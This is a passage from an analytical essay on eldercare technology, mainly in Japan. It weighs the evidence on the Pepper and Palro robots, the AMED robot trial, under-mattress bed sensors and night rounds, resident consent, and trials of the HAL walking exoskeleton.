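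*El País*'s "My robot and I" (2024) found Pepper still performing at Shintomi twice a week for about 20 people. While it played songs popular fifty years earlier, one resident dozed, a man drummed his fingers on the table, and a couple of women smiled and copied the arm movements. More people looked up when a support worker selected callisthenics similar to a routine shown on public television every morning. They began to join in as people on Pepper's chest screen demonstrated the exercises. Residents may have been responding mainly to the familiar routine, in which case a large television might have worked as well.

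At a care facility in another part of Tokyo, a session called "Let's play with Palro!" was also gaining popularity alongside crafts, karaoke and bingo, according to the medical news site STAT. Palro danced, told jokes and fortunes, and kept responding when people repeated a request.

Sakura's residents and staff enjoyed Pepper too, so these reports contradict Wright less than they seem to. He objects to the work it took to make the sessions succeed. Marshall, reviewing his book, concludes that the robots were worth little to residents unless staff took part at the same time. A reporter who visits for one afternoon usually misses the preparation and cannot tell whether the residents would have enjoyed karaoke more.

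### How long homes kept using them

Wright's finding that homes largely stopped using their robots within a few months applies to care robots in general, not only to lifting machines. He cites studies from an American and a Danish care home suggesting that one reason is the additional work robots create. Danish carers also gave up Telenoid, a remote-controlled Japanese robot, because it took too much time.

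The podcast host, citing Wright's book, says that 85 percent of Japanese businesses did not renew their Pepper leases in 2018. That figure covers all kinds of business, so the rate for care homes could be higher or lower. A shop that leased Pepper to attract customers may have had less use for it once people had seen it, whereas a care home needs activities for its residents every afternoon.

Shintomi kept Pepper in use for at least seven years. The robot's sessions were fixed in the weekly schedule, and somebody was there to run them. At the home in the Gulf Today article, Pepper was slumped in a corner until staff restarted it for the exercise class, so it is hard to say how often residents saw it in use when there were no visitors.

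### The government trial of 2016 and 2017

The Japanese government funded a much larger test of communication robots, a category that includes Pepper, Palro and simpler talking toys. From August 2016 to March 2017, the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED) sent about 1,000 robots of 17 kinds to 98 care facilities, where 866 people aged 65 or older took part. In June 2017, the Yomiuri Shimbun's *Robots help improve independence of elderly* reported AMED's announcement that the participants' degree of independent living had increased by 34 percent.

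Care workers and other staff rated each participant before and after contact with a robot. They answered about 60 questions, such as whether the person could walk to the bathroom or brush her teeth, on scales with five to eight levels. The questions followed the World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health, which distinguishes what a person can do (capacity) from what she does in daily life (performance). According to AMED, the researchers gave more weight to performance.

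An 88-year-old woman in the trial spent most of the day lying in her room. When a robot detected that she had been on her bed for a long time, it suggested some tea, and she went to the living room with her walker and made it. She evidently could make tea already, so the change was in her performance rather than her capacity. This is a gain in functional independence if it lasts, because people who stop doing things tend to lose the ability to do them. She also kept control over her day, since she could ignore the suggestion.

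Her robot had little in common with a Pepper leading an exercise class. The trial had more robots than participants, so many people probably used one individually. In one group of homes, the operator Haseko Senior Holdings and its partners used 26 Palros, 26 robots called Monami and only five Peppers. An average across 17 kinds of robot is therefore very weak evidence about exercise classes.

It is also unclear from the newspaper article whether the 34 percent means that the average rating rose by about a third or that about a third of the people improved. A percentage increase in a rating would not mean much anyway, because going from level two to level three on such a scale is not the same as becoming 50 percent more independent.

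A more serious problem is that the published account reports no comparison group. Residents may have become more active because the trial brought them extra attention, or because staff who had to answer 60 questions about a person began to notice what she could do. The staff also knew who had used a robot, which may have influenced their ratings.

Some participants dropped out as well. AMED reports that one group of homes had data on 116 people at the start and 98 at the end. In another group, the number fell from 46 to 31. If people who fell ill or disliked the robots were more likely to leave, those who remained would look better on average even if no individual had improved.

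After these results, the government considered making communication robots a development priority, and they now have their own item on the official list. The evidence for this decision was weak, but it justified a randomised trial of robots that prompt people to get up.

Later research has not settled the matter. Tokyo Seishinkai, a social welfare corporation, sponsored a study listed on MedPath as *Effect of communication robots coordinated with monitoring system on elderly people care*. The entry cites a 2018 article on a multicentre "quasi-experimental" study, meaning one that compares conditions without randomly assigning people to them. *Longitudinal changes following the introduction of socially assistive robots* draws on a focus group about changes in residents and carers, with nine people from two nursing homes who all had experience operating the robots. Such people can explain how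 benefits might come about, but they are less likely than others to have given up on the robots.

### Pepper after 2020, and language models

SoftBank paused production of Pepper in 2020 because of low demand, according to Bridgehead Communications' *Robo-care or human touch* (2024). In Britain, a Pepper cost £19,000, more than the average care worker earned in a year. The model has since been discontinued, so the Peppers still leading exercise in Japanese homes are old.

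Large language models have removed one of Pepper's main limitations, its dependence on a script. A robot that uses one can respond to an unexpected remark or talk about a resident's home town. With good enough speech recognition, a carer could also ask it aloud for a particular song, which Sakura's manager could not do with his trial robot.

But the sessions at Sakura took so much work because residents could not see or hear the robot well, some needed a person to follow, and staff had to fetch the robot and keep it running. A better voice would help residents hear it, but better conversation from a language model would not change the robot's height or save staff the trip from the storeroom. Conversation is also difficult for a robot in a room of twenty people, because several may speak at once and some speak indistinctly.

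In Japan, developers have so far put more effort into AI companions for one person at a time. The visitor who saw Pepper in Tokyo in 2026 also saw prototypes of conversational dolls for lonely older people, while the exercise class still depended on the old robot and its handler. Telecare Aware's *A lighter update* reports that Pepper has been refitted with AI at San Diego State University in California, where researchers want it to detect early signs of mental health problems from speech patterns, voice pitch and changes in the eyes. In that role, the robot would see one patient at a time in a clinician's office.

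## Bed sensors and the night shift

Many Japanese care homes have put pressure sensors under residents' mattresses so that night staff can see on a screen who is asleep, awake or out of bed. Unlike Pepper, a bed sensor works without the residents' attention or a carer beside it. It also doesn't help residents directly. When it signals that a woman has left her bed at two in the morning, a carer may help her to the toilet or put her back to bed.

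### From pressure to signals

Nemuri SCAN (*nemuri* means sleep), from the Japanese manufacturer Paramount Bed, is a flat sheet 78 centimetres wide and less than 2 centimetres thick. Two hospital studies that used it, *Association of Systemic Inflammation with Nocturnal Sleeping Time Among Terminally Ill Patients* and *An Automated Algorithm for Determining Sleep Using Single-Channel Electroencephalography to Detect Delirium*, describe a sensor that lies under the upper half of the mattress and measures pressure 16 times a second. Turning over changes the pressure much more than breathing and heartbeats do. The software filters out the slight changes and gives the larger movements in each minute a score between 0 and 960, the number of readings in a minute. A proprietary algorithm then classifies the person as asleep or awake for each minute. The sensor also estimates breathing and heart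 rates.

Because the sensor relies on movement, a person who lies awake without stirring can look asleep. *Validity of an under-mattress sensor for objective sleep measurement* (Nagatomo, Masuyama and colleagues, 2020) compared it with full laboratory sleep recording in intensive care patients. A later review, *Unobtrusive Bed Monitor State of the Art*, summarises the result as moderate agreement, with high sensitivity (the sensor detected most of the patients' sleep) and poor specificity (it often recorded wakefulness as sleep). Intensive care patients probably move less than care home residents, so the sensor may do better in a care home. Even there, a resident who lies still and needs the toilet may appear on the screen as sleeping.

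Staff see the results on a computer, tablet or phone. At one Tokyo nursing home, a monitor at the staff station showed whether each resident was asleep or awake, and whether they were lying, sitting or leaving the bed. Homes can also set alerts. Shizuoka City's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料*, a report on a project to introduce digital tools in care, describes one alert for sitting up and another for leaving the bed. The second sounds about 15 seconds after the resident leaves the bed, when she may already be halfway across the room. According to the report, the sensor misses some movements and cannot pick up every resident's breathing and heartbeat. When a resident dies in bed, the system shows her as out of bed, apparently because it no longer detects a living body.

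### What the sensors should improve

In a home without sensors, a carer typically opens every bedroom door at fixed times during the night. At the Shizuoka group home, a small home for people with dementia, carers had to put their face close to a resident's to check that she was breathing, which sometimes woke her. *Sleep in Residential Aged Care* quotes a resident in Australia who could not get to sleep after staff looked in at 11 p.m. Rounds meant to prevent falls can also cause them. A private care home in Tochigi Prefecture told the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare that some residents noticed the carer coming, got up and fell.

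Bed sensors should let staff skip visits to residents who are sleeping soundly, so that residents sleep better. They should also reduce falls, because carers learn sooner that somebody is getting up, and let staff offer help with the toilet when a resident is already awake. In *Implementing AI-Driven Bed Sensors*, Canadian care workers who had not yet used the technology similarly expected to stop waking patients with flashlights and to have less work.

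These benefits do not necessarily occur together. Staff save time when the screen shows that a resident is asleep, but responding to an alert that she is up takes time. If staff used to notice only some of the times residents got up at night, a sensor that reports nearly all of them will add work.

### Studies of night staff

In *Comparison of the Mental Burden on Nursing Care Providers* (2022), Itoh, Tan and colleagues tested whether sensors relieved staff at the Tokyo home. The fourth floor had sensors in all 40 of its private rooms, and the fifth floor had none. After eight weeks, they compared questionnaire results from 12 carers on the fourth floor and 10 on the fifth. The questionnaire's total score rises with tension, anger, fatigue and other bad moods. On average, it fell by 3.67 points on the floor with sensors and rose by 4.70 on the other.

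The researchers had decided that a difference of 8 points would matter clinically, and they found one of 8.37. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 32 points in favour of the sensors to 15 points against them. With only 22 carers, the study could not distinguish a large benefit from a considerable harm, so it is poor evidence either way on whether sensors help staff.

An older study in Osaka had a clearer result. *The unrestrained monitoring system and its influence on the care staff* (Uchida, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2011) compared ten carers who had a bed monitoring system for a month with ten at the same home who did not. Stress scores and the number of nappy changes fell in the group with the system. Fewer changes may mean that carers stopped disturbing residents who were dry, or that wet residents waited longer, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

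Obayashi, Kodate and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Impact of Safety Monitoring Devices on Care Work and Processes*, timed night work in Tokyo nursing homes before and after the homes began using a different device, a sensor with an infrared camera. Two colleagues followed the two carers on duty each night and recorded every minute under one of 33 tasks. The carers' total time on tasks rose slightly, from 978 to 1,033 minutes. The share spent helping residents move about rose from 4 to 9 percent, which would be from about 39 to 93 minutes. Staff answered call bells faster and also took longer breaks.

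This is the most encouraging time study, because it suggests that staff used the device to give more help. But the researchers observed the care of 30 residents on only three nights before the change and two after it, so a single restless resident could have accounted for much of the difference. "Mobility" help at night can also mean two quite different things, walking a resident to the toilet or steering her back to bed.

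### The Kanagawa trial

A much larger randomised trial should give better answers. Goto and colleagues from several Japanese universities registered it in November 2025 as *The Impact of Monitoring Device* (Goto, 2025). They planned to enrol about 640 residents and 600 care workers at some 20 facilities in Kanagawa, the prefecture where Sakura is. The researchers pair similar floors or facilities, then randomly choose one of each pair to get Nemuri SCAN under every mattress. The others continue their usual rounds and get the sensors afterwards.

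The five main outcomes are staff stress, the number of steps staff walk, residents' sleep, falls, and residents' well-being, which carers rate on the residents' behalf using the WHO-5. The team will also record the number and purpose of night visits and the use of physical restraints. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

Even when it does, the trial may not settle whether sensors prevent falls. The main period was to last about six weeks, from 21 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. If each resident had one fall a year at night, the 320 residents without sensors would have about 36 falls in that time. The sensors would have to prevent roughly 40 percent of falls for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, and more than that because residents on the same floor are similar. The trial is better suited to measuring steps and visits, which happen every night.

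### What homes did with their rounds

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked about night rounds in its autumn 2025 survey. Of 2,705 services using monitoring sensors, 40.4 percent had moved from fixed rounds to visits based on residents' condition, 35.8 percent had made rounds less frequent, and 20.8 percent had limited them to certain residents or areas. Services could give several answers, so these groups overlap. A quarter had not changed their rounds, and only 3.3 percent had cut night staff.

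Most of the services (77.6 percent) still made fixed rounds for residents who needed visits at night. One likely reason is that only 32.9 percent of services with sensors had enough of them to monitor every resident, so staff at the others still had to check some residents in person.

In the Health Ministry's field trials of fiscal 2024, visits on fixed rounds fell from 7.3 to 4.0 a night. The ministry's text gives these figures per worker, but the chart gives them per resident, which is more plausible because a worker with twenty residents would make far more than seven visits. Checks of nappies and pads rose from 0.5 to 0.8 a night. Some staff said they went into rooms more often because they could now see what residents were doing.

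The ministry's trials do not support the claim that residents felt better. Staff rated 126 residents on the WHO-5 well-being index before and after the sensors arrived. The share scoring at least 14 of the 25 raw points fell from 65 percent to 55 percent and then to 48 percent. The trials had no comparison group, and frail people often decline within a few months, so the sensors may not have caused the drop. In the last survey, though, 46 of 52 staff wanted to keep using the devices.

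The time saved can be small, as it was at the Shizuoka group home. Carers there had made four rounds a night of about five minutes each. When they checked a screen instead, the total fell from 20 minutes to less than five. They may have valued their peace of mind more than the time saved. Before the change, five of six carers worried a great deal about waking residents, and afterwards only one of seven did. But nearly all of them remained very anxious about falls.

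### More care per worker, or more care per resident?

The largest reported gain in care comes from Finland. Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026), in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services*, compared 34 units that used night-time monitoring, including motion detectors, wearables and sensing floors, with 18 that did not. Staff recorded their working time for a week. In units with monitoring, each night shift included 45 more minutes of direct care (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 81 minutes). These units also had about half a worker fewer at night per 24 residents.

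Together, the two results could mean less care for residents. On average, a unit of 24 residents had about 1.5 night workers without monitoring and 1.0 with it. Forty-five extra minutes from the remaining worker make up for the missing half-worker only if a night worker would otherwise give less than about 100 minutes of direct care. If she would give more, the residents get less in total, and she is busier simply because she has more of them to look after. The study also covered only a single point in time, and the units had chosen their own equipment. Those with monitoring tended to have less dependent residents, though the researchers adjusted for differences in care needs.

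Japanese officials have tested whether sensors let one worker look after more people. The Health Ministry estimated from trials in eight special nursing homes that a night worker could care for 27 percent more residents when every bed had a sensor. Results for individual homes ranged from 25 percent fewer residents to 88 percent more, and in six of the eight a second worker stood by to help when calls coincided. Eight group homes tried to reduce working time at night by giving staff longer breaks, but only one reached its target. In the other seven, as residents' abilities declined, staff spent more time watching and helping them.

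### How carers changed a system in China

A sensor system can look very different after carers have worked with it for a few months. *Caregivers' Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (2026), by Chang and Wang, reports on six months of ethnography in two Chinese nursing homes, one urban and one rural. Both homes were installing a system with motion detectors, pressure mats, bed-exit alarms, wearable trackers and microphones. Chang observed the work, and the researchers interviewed 30 frontline carers.

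Carers first wanted to know whether they could trust the alarms. One had heard claims that the system never gave a false alarm, so she dropped a weighted pillow from different heights to see whether the system would detect a fall. False alarms were frequent in the early weeks. One resident's Parkinson's tremor set off the pressure mat, and a carer spent two nights adjusting the mat, knowing that she would have to start again if the resident's medication changed. In the rehabilitation area, the motion sensors registered stretching exercises as falls. Staff there muted non-urgent alerts during therapy and checked a camera before raising the alarm.

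At first, the sensors did not replace any checking. While the system was unreliable, a young carer and her colleague checked rooms in person and kept a handwritten log. They continued even after two weeks without serious trouble, because a resident might fall without setting off an alarm. This was sensible, but it meant that staff did both the old work and the new. Junior carers did more of this double work, while experienced carers were better able to get a procedure changed.

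Day and night staff also disagreed about whether to use the sensors mainly to prevent falls or to protect sleep. After weeks of argument, they agreed on separate settings for each shift and made a laminated flowchart, which one carer called "our peace treaty between shifts".

Chang and Wang present all this as skilled adaptation, and much of it was. But both homes were demonstration facilities that required carers to have a college degree, and engineers were still improving the system in response to the carers' comments. A home that buys a finished product and has one tired worker on duty may turn the alarm down instead.

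Reports from other countries describe similar reliability problems. Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025), in *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, surveyed staff at three Canadian homes with under-bed sensors. Although 88 percent found the display easy to understand, only 54 percent trusted the notifications. Overloaded Wi-Fi delayed alerts, and cleaners dislodged sensors when they moved the beds. Franciosi and Magtibay, in *Staff Experiences and Resident Safety Outcomes with Non-Wearable Sleep Monitoring Technology* (2026), also report wrong readings for residents of unusual body weight. At Friend, a health facility for older people in Japan's Ehime Prefecture, care staff found frequent sensor calls at night among their heaviest burdens. The facility responded by buying beds with adjustable sensors.

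### What families hear

Carers in the Chinese homes rarely brought up sensor data with families. When a daughter asked about her father's progress, one experienced carer told her about his physiotherapy and explained that the number of alerts had dropped as he became more confident at walking. After a family read a log of alerts as proof that staff were missing calls, another carer began explaining first that a sudden increase often means staff are catching problems early.

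Both explanations may be true, but a family cannot easily check them. Alerts can drop because a man walks more steadily or because he has given up getting out of bed, and they can rise because of better detection, more falls or a badly adjusted sensor. His family would learn more about how he is doing from how often he walked to the toilet and how often he fell.

The homes also taught new staff to describe the system as a way of noticing small changes early, rather than as monitoring. When carers prepared material for visitors, one objected to opening with a graph of falling accident rates because it risked presenting residents as problems to be fixed. They kept the graph but added anonymous stories about residents returning to ordinary activities, which was more respectful of the residents and also better publicity.

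### Privacy and consent

Some of the Chinese carers questioned the system on the residents' behalf. One asked during training why a bathroom needed a microphone. Another switched off a voice-activated alert because a resident seemed uneasy near the device, and then worried that somebody would notice. Staff eventually agreed that sensors should not directly face a bed and that a resident should give at least verbal consent before anyone installed one. When families began to gather in the renovated lounges, carers moved the sensors away so that visitors would not feel watched.

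Other changes made the equipment less noticeable. A woman with dementia kept pointing at the blinking light on a motion sensor, saying it was broken and trying to unplug it. Her carer covered the light with frosted tape, and afterwards the woman walked past without comment. Chang and Wang see this as fitting the device to how she perceived the world. The tape spared her a daily worry, but it also hid the only sign she had that the device was on, and so took away her chance to object. She may have been complaining about more than a fault.

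When a resident pushes away Paro, the robot seal, a carer can treat that as refusal, but residents will not push away a sensor under the mattress that they cannot see or feel. The sensor collects intimate information every night: when a resident sleeps, how fast she breathes and how long she is out of bed. Paramount Bed also offers a linked camera, Nemuri SCAN eye, which reveals much more. Staff therefore have to tell residents about the equipment, more than once if they forget, and ask whether they mind.

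Finnish residents rent their rooms in assisted living, so the rooms are legally their homes. Väisänen and colleagues note that many technologies there require written informed consent, and that this can complicate monitoring for people with dementia. That difficulty is also a reason for the rule, because these residents are the least able to find out about a sensor for themselves.

The best privacy argument for bed sensors is that night rounds are also intrusive. A stranger with a torch who opens the door every two hours sees more than a pressure sheet records, and wakes people. Many residents would probably prefer the sensor if the home offered them the choice. Having that choice would give them some control over their care, which they do not gain when the home decides for them. The options would have to include keeping the rounds, or having neither if the resident accepts the risk.

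Consent to the sensor does not settle who sees the data or what they do with it. The Chinese carers gave physicians full records but gave managers only trends for each unit. They also refused to enter the system's risk scores in care logs, after one objected to letting a computer influence whether a resident got fewer visits. Many Japanese homes use sensors to decide who needs fewer visits. That is reasonable for a sound sleeper, but some residents may have welcomed the visits.

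### Help to the toilet, or back to bed

A bed-exit alarm helps a resident most when she wants to go somewhere, can get there with support, and has a carer who comes in time to go with her. A Health Ministry report on disability services describes a resident who used to get up at night to go to the toilet and often did not reach it in time. Nemuri SCAN let staff see when the resident stood up, and accidents, including slips on urine, almost stopped. This is one facility's account and it gives no figures, but the mechanism is convincing. The resident still got up and went to the toilet, and help arrived sooner.

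The Shizuoka group home drew up rules with a similar aim. One resident takes a sleeping drug and is likely to be incontinent if more than two hours pass, so a carer takes her to the toilet between one and two o'clock, at a time when the screen shows her as awake. Another resident tends to remove their pad before getting up. Staff use a floor sensor for this resident because the sitting-up alert would go off too often, and they also visit if the screen shows a long period of wakefulness around medication times.

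For several others, the example rules specify only that a carer must go in when the resident sits up. The carer decides whether to offer her arm or tell the resident to lie down. If she always tells the resident to lie down, the alarm works as a restraint, even though nothing holds the resident in bed. The resident learns that someone will come to stop her whenever she tries to get up, and may eventually give up trying. She would lose control over her night and, if she walks less, probably some of her ability to walk.

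A fall-prevention target encourages this use, because a resident who stays in bed will not fall on the way to the toilet. The Shizuoka report warns against expecting too much of the sensor in preventing falls. Staff at other homes run by the same organisation saw it mainly as a way to prevent them, and the report says that this could increase the risk. Sensors may still reduce conventional restraint if they lead a home to stop using belts or high bed rails. The Kanagawa trial will count physical restraints, but that count would presumably miss a woman whom carers send back to bed five times a night. A home could find such cases by recording, after each alarm, whether the resident went where she wanted to go or lay down again.

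An alarm that sounds when a resident sits up gives a carer more time to reach her, but it also means that she cannot sit on the edge of her own bed for ten minutes without a visit. If the alarm sounds only when she leaves the bed, she can sit there undisturbed, but the alert may come too late to prevent a fall. A carer who knows her can choose between the two settings based on how steady she is and what she usually wants, and should ask her which she prefers if she is able to answer.

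Some residents get up without needing anything. At the Chinese homes, carers often suspended the bed-exit alerts for people who walked about at night and checked on them in person instead. One carer said that pacing was part of how a resident coped, and not necessarily something to suppress. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* describes staff in Sweden who could see on a camera that a resident was walking safely around the room, so they did not go in. The camera intruded more on her privacy than a bed sensor would, but it left her freer to walk, because a bed sensor shows only that the bed is empty.

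All of this takes time at night, when few people are on duty. In the special nursing homes where the Health Ministry ran its trials, a night worker normally looked after 13 to 29 residents. The one group home that reduced its night staffing had shared information about each resident's risk of falling beforehand. Its staff still found that one worker could hardly cope when several people woke at once, and that it took too long to reach another floor. A carer with ten minutes to spare can walk a resident to the toilet and wait outside the door, but if a second alarm is sounding upstairs, she will probably ask the resident to lie down again.

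## The HAL walking suit and machines the user controls

HAL (Hybrid Assistive Limb) is a motorised frame for the hips and legs that weighs about 15 kilograms. It detects signals from the wearer's muscles and helps the wearer's own legs to move, whereas a bed sensor sends its signal to a carer, who decides how to respond. Yoshiyuki Sankai, an engineering professor at the University of Tsukuba, invented HAL and runs Cyberdyne, the company that makes it. Its best-documented use is in hospital training, which is meant to help patients walk better without the suit, although HAL looks like the machine many people imagine when they hear that robots will help older people walk unaided.

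### How HAL adds force to a movement

When a person tries to bend a knee, the brain sends a command through the spinal cord and nerves to the thigh. The active muscle fibres produce a small voltage, which reaches the skin. A weakened muscle may still produce this voltage when it can no longer move the leg properly. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2015), the review of HAL by Japan's medical device regulator, explains how the suit uses the signal:

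1. Staff feel where the muscles that bend and straighten the hip and knee contract most strongly, and stick electrodes on the skin there.
2. The wearer tries to take a step. The electrodes pick up the voltages, while other sensors measure the angles of the joints, the tilt of the trunk and the pressure under the feet.
3. Motors at the hip and knee push in the intended direction, with a force that depends on the strength of the signal.
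4. The operator adjusts the sensitivity, the amount of force, and the balance between bending and straightening.

If the signals are too weak, HAL can follow a pre-programmed walking pattern instead. Another setting offsets the suit's weight and friction. If an electrode comes off, the controller beeps and the software treats the missing signal as zero, so the motors don't push the leg at random.

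Bender tried part of the suit in Cyberdyne's showroom, with sensors on his upper arm and forearm. The robotic arm moved up and down with his own. When an employee held his arm still and told him to keep pushing, the robotic arm rose anyway, because his muscles were still sending the signal.

*Cybernic treatment with wearable cyborg Hybrid Assistive Limb (HAL) improves ambulatory function* (Nakajima, Sankai and colleagues, 2021) describes the 40-minute training sessions in the trial that led to HAL's approval in Japan. Patients warmed up, walked for 20 to 30 minutes, rested and cooled down. A wheeled hoist with belts moved with them in case they fell. Staff had to complete at least four hours of instruction and pass an exam before operating the suit.

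Sankai attributes any lasting effect to a feedback loop. The wearer intends a step, the suit helps complete it, and nerves in the muscles, joints and skin send signals about the movement back to the brain. Repeating this many times is supposed to strengthen the connections between nerves and muscles. This remains a hypothesis, because the trial's main measure was how far people walked, which can improve for other reasons.

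### Therapy or walking aid

Patients can use HAL as therapy, wearing it for some weeks in the hope of walking better without it, or as an aid that improves their walking only while they wear it. The popular promise is that HAL will work as an aid. Bender describes a 2010 meeting in Düsseldorf where Sankai's able-bodied assistant strode across the stage in the suit and lifted a pile of heavy weights. Sankai told the audience that HAL could help disabled people walk independently and reduce the physical strain on carers.

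Minoru Murata, Bender's landlord in Tokyo, also had an aid in mind when he asked when he could get one. He could no longer manage the steep stairs in his house, his bed was in the living room, and he missed travelling abroad. When Bender said he would have to wait, Murata replied, "Well, tell them to hurry up and make something I can use!"

According to PMDA, Cyberdyne's 2009 "Living Support" model of HAL is not a medical device and only supports leg movement, while its medical model is meant to have a therapeutic effect. The Living Support model's Japanese name includes *jiritsu shien*, the policy term for support for independence, but hospitals have used it for therapy too. Niigata National Hospital's *HTLV-1 関連脊髄症と遺伝性痙性対麻痺で HAL を使用して歩行リハビリテーションを行う患者様へのご連絡* (2023), a notice to patients with one of two spinal cord diseases, explains that the hospital had trained them with the Living Support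 model and was switching to the medical one. The hospital assured them that the training would work equally well.

The medical model could hardly serve as an aid at home. CYBERDYNE's hospital guide, *HAL医療用下肢タイプ 適正使用ガイド* (2023), warns that the suit cannot prevent falls by itself and may stop automatically if it detects a fault, so staff must use it with a hoist or something similar. A person who needs a hoist and a trained operator to walk in the suit has no more functional independence than when walking on a carer's arm.

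### Trials of HAL

Nakajima and colleagues randomly assigned 30 adults with rare muscle and nerve diseases to two groups. One group did nine sessions with only the hoist, followed by nine with the hoist and HAL, and the other group did the reverse. The researchers tested everyone without the suit. The distance patients could walk in two minutes improved by 10 percentage points more after the HAL sessions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 19.5. Since patients covered about 65 metres at the start, the difference was roughly 6.5 metres.

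The gain was modest, and the trial had several weaknesses. Only 24 of the 30 patients were in the final analysis, the patients and the staff who trained them knew which sessions included HAL, and the research team included Sankai and his company. The patients also did not become measurably more independent in everyday tasks. Their scores on the Barthel Index, which measures this independence, did not improve significantly. Of the secondary measures, only muscle strength and the number of steps per minute did. The index gives full marks for walking to anyone who can cover 45 metres without help or a walker, so a patient can walk further without scoring higher.

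Cyberdyne applied to market HAL as a treatment that slows muscle wasting, but the approved wording covers only better walking. PMDA considered the data insufficient to judge long-term effects but recommended approving HAL, and the ministry's committee required a follow-up survey of patients as a condition.

Results after a stroke are less favourable. Wall, Borg and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized controlled study incorporating an electromechanical gait machine*, studied 32 patients in Stockholm who had had a stroke about five weeks earlier and could not walk without continuous support. Half, chosen at random, trained with HAL four days a week for four weeks in addition to ordinary rehabilitation. They walked on a treadmill in a harness that initially carried 30 percent of their weight. On average, they covered about 250 metres in the first session and 933 metres in the last.

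Assessors who did not know who had used HAL found no difference between the groups in walking, balance, leg movement or Barthel scores, either after the four weeks or six months after the stroke. Both groups improved a great deal. The median Barthel score rose from 35 to 90 with HAL and from 40 to 90 without it. The HAL group did about twice as many walking sessions, a median of 22 against 10.5, and HAL sessions nearly always took two physiotherapists. However, the HAL group did fewer ordinary sessions than the other group, which may have given them less practice at walking on a floor.

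The Stockholm trial was designed to detect a difference of one level on a six-level walking scale, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Patients' own ratings don't settle whether HAL helped more, since those who used it rated its benefit at 9 out of 10 and those in the other group rated ordinary training at 9.5.

A smaller study, *Effects of Gait Treatment With a Single-Leg Hybrid Assistive Limb System*, did find that patients with a recent stroke became more independent in walking after treatment with HAL. However, the 12 patients who used HAL were in a university hospital and the 10 who did not were in other hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals may explain the result.

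Few people in these trials were old. The average age was about 56 in the Japanese trial, and the Stockholm department mostly treats people between 18 and 67. The Japanese trial excluded people with severe osteoporosis or badly arthritic joints, and anyone shorter than 150 centimetres, which would rule out many women in a Japanese care home.

*Training with Hybrid Assistive Limb for walking function after total knee arthroplasty* is more relevant to eldercare. After a knee replacement, nine patients with an average age of 74 trained with HAL in sessions of about 15 minutes, and ten with an average age of 78 had conventional rehabilitation. Total therapy time was similar. The HAL group walked faster at four and eight weeks, though the age gap may explain part of the difference. Yakabe, Yasunaga and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Short-Term Interactive Biofeedback Therapy*, tried a version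 of HAL for the lower back with people over 65 at a day-care centre. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not separate the effect of the suit from that of the exercise.

### Who gets to train with HAL

Japanese health insurance has paid for training with the medical model since 2016. It initially covered eight conditions. Four are muscle diseases: muscular dystrophy, congenital myopathy, distal myopathy and inclusion body myositis. The other four damage the nerves that control the muscles: Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, spinal muscular atrophy, and spinal and bulbar muscular atrophy. In 2023 the Health Ministry added two diseases of the spinal cord, HTLV-1-associated myelopathy and hereditary spastic paraplegia. About 4,500 people in Japan have one of these two diseases, according to CYBERDYNE's *Insurance coverage approved for the treatment of HAM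 and Hereditary Spastic Paraplegia* (2023). Hospitals receive 11,000 yen (1,100 points) per day of treatment.

The list had not changed by May 2026, according to jRCT's *A study of surface electromyographic activity (RMS) and IMU-based motion assessment* (2026), an entry in the government's trial registry. It does not include stroke, though doctors can use HAL for other patients at their own discretion. *Effectiveness of a Walking Program Involving the Hybrid Assistive Limb* (Tsurushima, Mizukami and colleagues, 2019) describes a planned randomised trial for stroke patients whose recovery had stalled. Murata's partial paralysis resembled the effects of a stroke, so fifteen years after his question, this insurance would probably not pay for him to train with HAL in a hospital, let alone use it at home.

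Bender found that the shift towards therapy owed much to doctors in Germany. Most of the officials and managers at the Düsseldorf meeting doubted that HAL would work there. But Thomas Schildhauer, a trauma surgeon, had seen that patients with spinal injuries recovered the most function if they moved their limbs as early and as much as possible after surgery. He thought HAL could help them do so. His pilot project led to European certification, a Cyberdyne training centre beside his hospital, and a research trial. Bender told Seaver that it was hard to separate the use of robots in places like this from their technical development in company laboratories.

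One participant in the German trial, a young woman called Jenny, needed crutches to walk after an accident had partly severed her spinal cord. She told Bender that she had made significant progress with HAL and wanted to continue. But the trial had ended and German health insurance did not cover the training, so her friends raised money through a campaign called "Run Jenny Run". Jenny did not expect to run again, but she valued a much smaller improvement enough to keep training for it. Nobody could tell from her case how much of her progress was due to the suit.

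### Lighter devices and everyday tasks

Some exoskeletons are meant for personal use, but not everyone can use them. *Robotic Rehabilitation in Spinal Cord Injury*, a review, notes that suits such as ReWalk typically require crutches or a walker, strong arms and good control of the trunk. Severe osteoporosis or an inability to follow instructions may rule a person out. Putting the suit on and taking it off also takes time.

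Lighter devices assist only the hips. *Ultra-lightweight robotic hip exoskeleton with anti-phase torque symmetry for enhanced walking efficiency* describes one that weighs 1.6 kilograms. Older adults' average walking speed rose from 1.18 to 1.34 metres per second over an exercise programme with it. That gain of 0.16 is slightly more than the 0.13 that researchers consider noticeable. But these people already walked well, whereas the median stroke patient in Stockholm walked at about 0.17 metres per second after four weeks of rehabilitation.

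*Powered single hip joint exoskeletons for gait rehabilitation* combines 14 trials and finds that training with these devices raised maximum walking speed by 0.13 metres per second and lengthened steps by 6 centimetres. Other measures of walking did not differ significantly. A higher maximum speed helps people cross a road but does not necessarily make them go out more. Among the studies of healthy older people in *A State-of-the-Art of Exoskeletons in Line with the WHO's Vision*, one found that participants spent less time sitting still, and another found no significant change in their daily steps.

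There is less evidence for using exoskeletons as an aid. *Bilateral hip exoskeleton assistance enables faster walking* reports that people with lasting walking problems after a stroke walked faster with powered help at both hips. In *Understanding the perspectives of older adults and physiotherapists on home-based lower-limb exoskeletons*, older people and physiotherapists discussing what they would want from a device at home also mentioned climbing stairs, picking things up from the floor, shopping and getting up after a fall. A study of functional independence would have to test whether the wearer can put on the device and do these things alone.

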